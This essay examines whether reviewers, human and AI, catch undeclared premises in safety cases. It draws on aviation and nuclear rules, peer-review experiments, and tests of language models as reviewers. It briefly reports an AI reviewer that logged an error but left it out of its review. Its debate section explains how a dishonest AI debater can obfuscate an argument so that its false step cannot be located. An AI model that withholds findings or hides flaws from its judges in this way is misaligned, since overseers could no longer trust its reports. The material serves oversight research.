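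Researchers have had much the same dispute about frontier AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Bowen and colleagues claim that, under British military standards, testing can stop once there is one compelling safety case. Feakins and colleagues reject this too, because military engineers have to keep reassessing a system until they retire it.

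They criticize one published safety case template for arguing that a model can't help with serious cyberattacks. Its claim that the model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" rests directly on evidence, with no argument to show readers why the test results support that conclusion. The notation did make this gap easy to find, since the argument is visibly missing from the diagram.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to a part of the same template with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. They doubted that developers could often reach this, especially where a component depends on a forecast. They found it hard to produce credible numbers at all, but thought the attempt improved the safety case.

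Under their calculation, an author who left out three of the seven components would need only 98.7 per cent confidence in each of the other four. The argument would look stronger because it was less complete. A regulator who set a required confidence level without checking for missing premises would reward the omissions that the method is supposed to expose. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers bring in outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws, because developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems.

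### Who decides that something is new

| Rule | What triggers extra review | Who judges first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Special conditions in aviation | A novel or unusual feature that existing standards do not adequately cover | The FAA, largely from the manufacturer's description |
| Changed product rule in aviation | A significant change, for instance one that invalidates the original assumptions | The manufacturer proposes an answer and the FAA decides |
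| Section 50.59 for nuclear plants | A yes to any of eight questions | The operator |
| EU AI Act | A substantial modification | The developer |
| Anthropic's policy | A significantly more capable model | Anthropic |

Under nearly all of these rules, the author is the first to judge what is new, and that judgement affects the outcome even where a regulator has the final word. The FAA had the power to treat MCAS as novel, but it relied on a description from a company that did not want it to. The argument notations have the same weakness, since the author decides what to write in the oval marked "A".

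A regulator can't remove this weakness by examining every change in advance, because it would need about as many engineers as the industry it regulates. Section 50.59 instead requires the operator to write down why a change does *not* need approval, send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months, and keep the records of changes to the plant until its licence ends. An inspector can check the reasoning in any of these evaluations.

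Two years is far too long for AI developers, but they could file the evaluation on the day of release. The hypothetical company would then have to explain in writing why model B needed no separate analysis and what "similar" meant. In the earlier calculation, fully reviewing a random quarter of such documents was enough to make honesty the company's better option.

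## Experiments on whether reviewers notice missing premises

The plan to examine a random quarter of routine filings assumed that a full examination always finds an undeclared premise. On the invented company's figures, honesty is the company's better choice under this plan only if a full examination finds the premise at least 37 per cent of the time. At 37 per cent, the chance of being caught is 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.75 × 0.1, or about one in six. Researchers have measured how often reviewers find known faults, mostly by planting errors in scientific papers and counting how many the reviewers report.

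### Errors planted in medical papers

In a 1998 study, William Baxt and colleagues sent a paper describing an invented drug trial, with ten major errors, to the reviewers of an American journal of emergency medicine. Of the 203 who replied, those who wanted to reject the paper found 39 per cent of the major errors, and the few who wanted to accept it found 17 per cent. Sixty-eight per cent of the reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

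An experiment at the BMJ, a British medical journal, had similar results the same year. On average, the 221 reviewers each commented on two of the eight weaknesses in a paper, and hiding the authors' names from them made no significant difference.

The journal then tested whether training helped reviewers find errors. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) added nine major and five minor errors to each of three published papers. About 600 reviewers read the first paper. One group then attended a day-long workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a third got no training. On the second paper, the trained groups found an average of about three major errors, and the untrained group found 2.1. On the third paper, some six months later, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. A 2016 meta-analysis, *Impact of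 interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined four trials of training, mentoring and feedback and found no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, though the estimate was imprecise.

Many planted errors are faults in the evidence, like the broken wind gauge in the drone example. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the planted error BMJ reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to treatments that favours one treatment. An undeclared assumption is more like Baxt's unsupported conclusion, because every reported fact can be correct and the conclusion can still fail to follow. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to catch most major errors, especially those about a study's context.

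An abstract for the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing, separates errors in a study from errors in the beliefs behind it, such as a doubtful diagnostic category. One person rated the BMJ's handling of 12 articles at 4.5 out of 5 for the first kind and 2 for the second. With only one rater, this is weak evidence, but it points the same way as Baxt's result.

The error counts may make reviewers look worse than they are. Trisha Greenhalgh, who unknowingly took part in one of the BMJ's experiments, explained in a letter to Times Higher Education that she had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more. A reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper doesn't need to list its other errors. But this can't explain the low counts among reviewers who didn't reject the papers, since they had reason to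 keep looking. In the BMJ's training study, these reviewers found fewer errors than those who did reject them, and fewer than 40 per cent noticed the biased randomisation.

### Agreeing on the method first

Some journals publish registered reports, in which reviewers assess the question and the method before the authors have any results. The journal promises to publish whatever the authors find, provided they follow the plan. Reviewers can therefore dispute a premise before anyone knows which conclusion it will support.

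In 2021 Anne Scheel and two colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the main hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports. The gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Journals may have rejected ordinary papers with negative results, or researchers may have adjusted their analyses until they got positive ones. Researchers may also choose the registered format for ideas they already doubt. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, but even among those that didn't, only about half supported the main hypothesis.

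The comparison is consistent with the idea that committing to a method early leaves less room for motivated reasoning. It doesn't show whether reviewers of registered reports notice more hidden premises.

Committing to a plan early helps only if somebody later compares the result with it. Medical researchers are supposed to register a trial's primary outcome (the main measure of whether the treatment works) in advance, but some then report a different one. This resembles adding an undeclared assumption to an argument, because they present the new measure as though it had been the plan all along.

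*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) examined 119 papers that had already been through journal review. The journals' reviewers had noticed 11 per cent of the switched outcomes and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the papers without one. Chauvin and colleagues then gave each paper to a junior researcher who had never reviewed a trial, with a short online course and a checklist that required a comparison with the register. These researchers noticed 61 per cent of the switched outcomes and wrongly flagged 23 per cent of the other papers.

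If ten papers in a hundred have a switched outcome, then at these rates the journals' reviewers would find one of the ten and wrongly accuse two honest authors, while the beginners would find six and wrongly accuse 21. Whether the extra detections justify the extra false accusations depends on how long it takes to clear each one, which here means reading one entry in a register. The beginners also had a much narrower job, since the journals' reviewers had to judge the whole paper, and this may explain part of the difference. Still, the journals' reviewers fall well short of the 37 per cent the random check needs, while the beginners comfortably exceed it.

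### Fallacies in real safety arguments

Experiments on safety cases are much rarer. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), reports a study in which two of the team separately read three real safety cases and marked all the faulty reasoning they found. After comparing notes, they agreed on 29 fallacies in a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically, 14 in a safety argument for the whole of European airspace, and two in the case for a Swiss radioactive waste store. The two aviation documents were preliminary, and the readers judged the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems.

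In one passage of the first document, four premises supported the claim that the design of pilots' training was valid. Only one concerned validity, and the other three stated that somebody had specified parts of the training.

The list of fallacies that came out of this work includes two that fit carry-over claims. One is unjustified comparison, and the other is what Greenwell and colleagues call oversimplification, which is using evidence from a model of a system without showing that the model matches the system. They left wishful thinking off the list because an author is very unlikely to write it down, and they assumed that safety arguments contain no deliberate deception. Their list would therefore help a reviewer find a gap but not work out how it got there.

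The two readers often marked different fallacies. In the first document, only four of the 29 fallacies were on both lists, partly because one reader stopped marking an error that kept recurring. In the airspace argument, one reader found ten fallacies and the other found eight, with four in common. This overlap gives an estimate of how many both readers missed, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. The first reader caught half of the fallacies that the second found. If the first reader also caught half of all the fallacies in the document, it contained about 20, of which the two readers found 14 and missed about six.

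The estimate assumes that the readers worked independently and that every fallacy was equally easy to spot. If some are obvious to everyone and others to nobody, the true number is higher. The method is still useful because a regulator can use two separate lists to guess roughly how much the reviewers missed, which it can't do with one.

Greenwell and colleagues did not test whether a diagram helps readers find such faults. The aviation documents, which contained most of the fallacies, already had diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, while the waste store's case was in bulleted prose. The documents differed in almost every other respect too, so comparing them can't show what effect the notation had. But the fallacies in the aviation documents do show that drawing an argument as a diagram doesn't by itself remove the gaps.

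### Language models as reviewers

People already use language models to review scientific papers on a large scale. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether such systems notice broken logic. They had a language model damage one step in the argument of each of nearly 150 papers about AI, for example by turning a correlation into a cause, adding a result that the experiments didn't support, or deleting the conditions under which a finding held. Deleting a condition creates something very like an undeclared assumption. For comparison, they also made harmless changes to spelling and layout.

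Altering the papers had no significant effect on the reviews. Dycke and Gurevych measured the average change in tone, score and attention to soundness, so a system could have spotted a few errors without affecting their result. *ProReviewer* (2026) counted how often systems named the planted error in 115 of the altered papers. Its own system did so in 27 per cent of them, and the rivals that ran on a far larger model did so in 15 to 21 per cent. In some cases the system recorded the error in its working log but left it out of the review.

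Newer models do much better on errors that are easier to define. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and gave them to 12 AI reviewers. The best one found 71 per cent of the errors in astrophysics, and a different one found 81 per cent in machine learning. The instructions mattered a great deal. The table gives the percentage of errors that three of the systems found in the astrophysics papers:

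| Type of error | Claude Code, one-sentence request | Claude Code, detailed instructions | Skepthical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misused citations | 9 | 27 | 47 |
| Numbers | 42 | 91 | 80 |
| Mathematics | 19 | 71 | 74 |
| General, such as a conflict between methods and results | 44 | 56 | 82 |
| All | 29 | 61 | 71 |

The first two columns both use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the same model and tools. It read the paper and replied when given the short request, but wrote and ran programs to check the numbers when given detailed instructions. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, combines several companies' models and ensures that each check is run.

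Of the inserted errors, misused citations are the most relevant to undeclared assumptions. Some of the altered papers credited a source with a method or conclusion that it doesn't contain, much as a safety case might cite a standard that doesn't cover the system. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. Skepthical is required to read them, which probably explains much of its lead in catching these errors. It had no such lead on the machine-learning papers, apparently because the models' training had already covered that literature well. Their training won't have covered a developer's internal test standard, so an AI reviewer of safety cases should probably be required to read it.

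Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and the judges considered only 3 per cent of them clearly false. Somebody would still have to sort through about seven objections per paper. The judges were also mostly language models, and a person checked the scoring of detections on only one paper.

These rates probably overstate how well AI reviewers would find an undeclared assumption. Zubeldia and colleagues left out missing controls and questions of interpretation because these lack clear right answers. Planted errors also tend to contradict something else in the document. In an example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the experimenters changed a claim that a method "performs comparably to prior methods" to say that it consistently beats them all. A reviewer can catch this by looking at the results. The invented company's sentence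 about model B contradicts nothing in its safety case, which doesn't mention the extra training.

*HiddenLens* (2026) tests a task closer to this one, finding hidden assumptions in written software requirements. Its system scored 0.79 on a measure that combines the share of assumptions found with the share of flags that are correct, compared with about 0.46 for a keyword search. The system starts by picking out ambiguous terms, so it might well flag "similar", but it would have more trouble with a hidden premise when the text contains no ambiguous word.

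### When models look for defeaters

*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) reported early on that language models could find both known and unforeseen defeaters in the safety cases of two systems. Judging the quality of such defeaters is harder. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed 171 AI-generated defeaters for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. One defeater was that the collider's argument relied entirely on a single monitoring system and assumed that it would always give timely warning, which is the kind of premise a reviewer would want to see.

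Two safety experts scored how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where it was and why it mattered. Rohlinger and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is zero when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and one when they always agree. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44.

The experts agreed least about the reasons given for the cruise control defeaters, where they gave the same score in 42 of 75 cases, about what chance predicts. But each expert found a reason missing or unacceptable in only one case. They mostly disagreed about whether a reason was specific or generic, which matters less to a reviewer deciding whether to follow it up.

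Rohlinger and colleagues would replace the experts' second review with a program trained on the defeaters both experts agreed on. This makes the scores more consistent, but it favors the easier cases and leaves out unusual objections that divided the experts, which might be the ones worth keeping.

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, asked four models, all now old, to review four complete safety and assurance cases. One model correctly objected that no evidence supported the claim that an infusion pump wouldn't overdose patients. Another extended the objection to a second claim that did have support, apparently because the two claims had the same label. The models also criticised references to outside documents that the experimenters had been unable to give them. These objections were useless to people who had the documents and knew that the evidence existed.

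Yu and colleagues rated how coherent, informative and useful the reviews were. They did not plant errors, so their ratings can't show how many faults the models missed. Claude's review in Anthropic's risk report is hard to interpret for the same reason. It would be easier to assess if someone had first removed a few premises from a copy of the report and counted how many of them Claude asked for.

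### A flaw that nobody can locate

In the examples so far, a reviewer who looked hard enough at the right step could see what was wrong with it. Researchers who study debate between AI systems have found a case where this isn't enough. In their proposal, two systems argue opposite sides of a question too difficult for the person judging it. One side breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other picks a false one for the judge to check.

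*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains how debate can fail because of the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater may be able to choose the smaller claims that make up an argument so that exactly one is false and neither side can feasibly work out which.

Suppose, for example, that a debater falsely says a number hundreds of digits long is prime, divides its possible factors into 100 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. A quick test can show the opponent that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the 100 claims must be false. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such a number, so the opponent can't identify a false one. In a real dispute the judge would have no quick test, and the dishonest debater would win if the judge insisted on seeing the error.

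In prover-estimator debate, the opponent is an *estimator*, which gives each claim a probability and no longer has to find the false one. The first debater, the *prover*, tries to show that the probabilities are wrong. If one range in 100 contains a factor and the estimator has no idea which, it gives each claim that a range contains no factor a probability of 99 per cent.

In a simplified version, the prover bets that all 100 claims are true. It gains 0.01 on each of the 99 true ones and loses 0.99 on the false one, so it breaks even. To make a gain, it would have to know where the factor is, which it can't find out either. The estimator's guesses only need to be good enough that the prover can't tell them from the truth.

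The guarantee holds only for stable arguments, meaning those where small errors in the probabilities don't change the answer. A long chain of steps can easily be unstable. If 100 independent steps each have a 99 per cent chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 37 per cent, but it drops to 13 per cent if each step's chance is 98 per cent.

The result is theoretical and concerns idealised debaters, but it suggests a change in how reviewers might work. A reviewer may have good grounds to think that one of a hundred premises is false without knowing which, and a process that accepts only specific objections ignores that doubt. Asking the reviewer for a probability for each premise would record the doubt. It could also let a reviewer hold up a release on vague unease alone, so the reviewer would need a reason for the overall doubt, such as a bad result that none of the premises seems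 to explain.

### What a proof checker can and cannot catch

Mathematicians can rule out unstated premises by writing a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check that every step follows. Lean can also list every axiom the proof depends on, including the placeholder that an author uses to skip a step. Any other condition has to appear in the statement of the theorem.

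Given only that model A passed a test, the invented company couldn't prove in Lean that model B is safe. The checker would reject the proof until the company added a premise, such as that any model similar to one that has passed is safe. Anyone could then read and dispute that premise.

But the company also has to define "safe" for the program. If it defines a safe model as one similar to a model that has passed the sabotage test, the proof is valid without any further premise. The contested assumption is now inside a definition, and the checker cannot detect that the definition is bad.

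Even so, a formal proof greatly reduces what people have to read. They can let the computer check thousands of steps and read only the theorem, its axioms and its definitions. Formalizing a safety case can't reduce the reading as much, because most of its claims are about how a model will behave in the world and rest on evidence that no proof can supply.

### From journals to safety reviews

Reviewers in the BMJ's training trial spent about two hours on each paper, while the team that examined Google DeepMind's safety case spent about four person-months and could go back over every premise. Journal experiments may therefore underestimate what a thorough safety review would find. The BMJ's reviewers also worked alone on papers that would not affect patients, and no treatment approval depended on their reviews.

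Other differences make safety review harder. Experimenters plant errors that they think a competent reader can find. A developer who wants to hide a premise chooses the wording, decides which test results to include, and may know what the last reviewer overlooked. A developer with a release at stake also has more reason to dispute an objection than a medical paper's author does.

Secrecy makes missing evidence harder to identify. A journal's reviewers can compare a trial with its public register, but an outside reviewer of a safety case may, like the models that Yu and colleagues tested, be unable to tell whether evidence is missing or just confidential. A reviewer who objects every time will often be mistaken, and the developer will learn to dismiss the objections, but assuming that the evidence exists will let a real gap through.

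Papers about AI safety also go through ordinary peer review, and a developer may later cite them as established. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, discusses one in which Anthropic researchers found that models' mistakes become more scattered as tasks get harder. They predicted that future systems would sometimes cause accidents but would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Kinne accepts the measurements but argues that reviewers at machine-learning conferences check the mathematics and not whether it supports such a prediction. She has founded a business around a different way of detecting failures, and she doesn't quote the reviews. But her claim about what reviewers check is consistent with Baxt's finding, and a safety case that relies on the prediction would need its own argument for the step from the measurements to the prediction.

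Using several reviewers can make up for low individual detection rates. In Baxt's study, 32 per cent of reviewers noticed the unsupported conclusion, a rate slightly too low for the random check to make the invented company declare its premise. If three such reviewers independently read each selected document, at least one would notice 69 per cent of the time. The company's overall chance of being caught would rise to about 25 per cent, and it would again do better to declare its premise.
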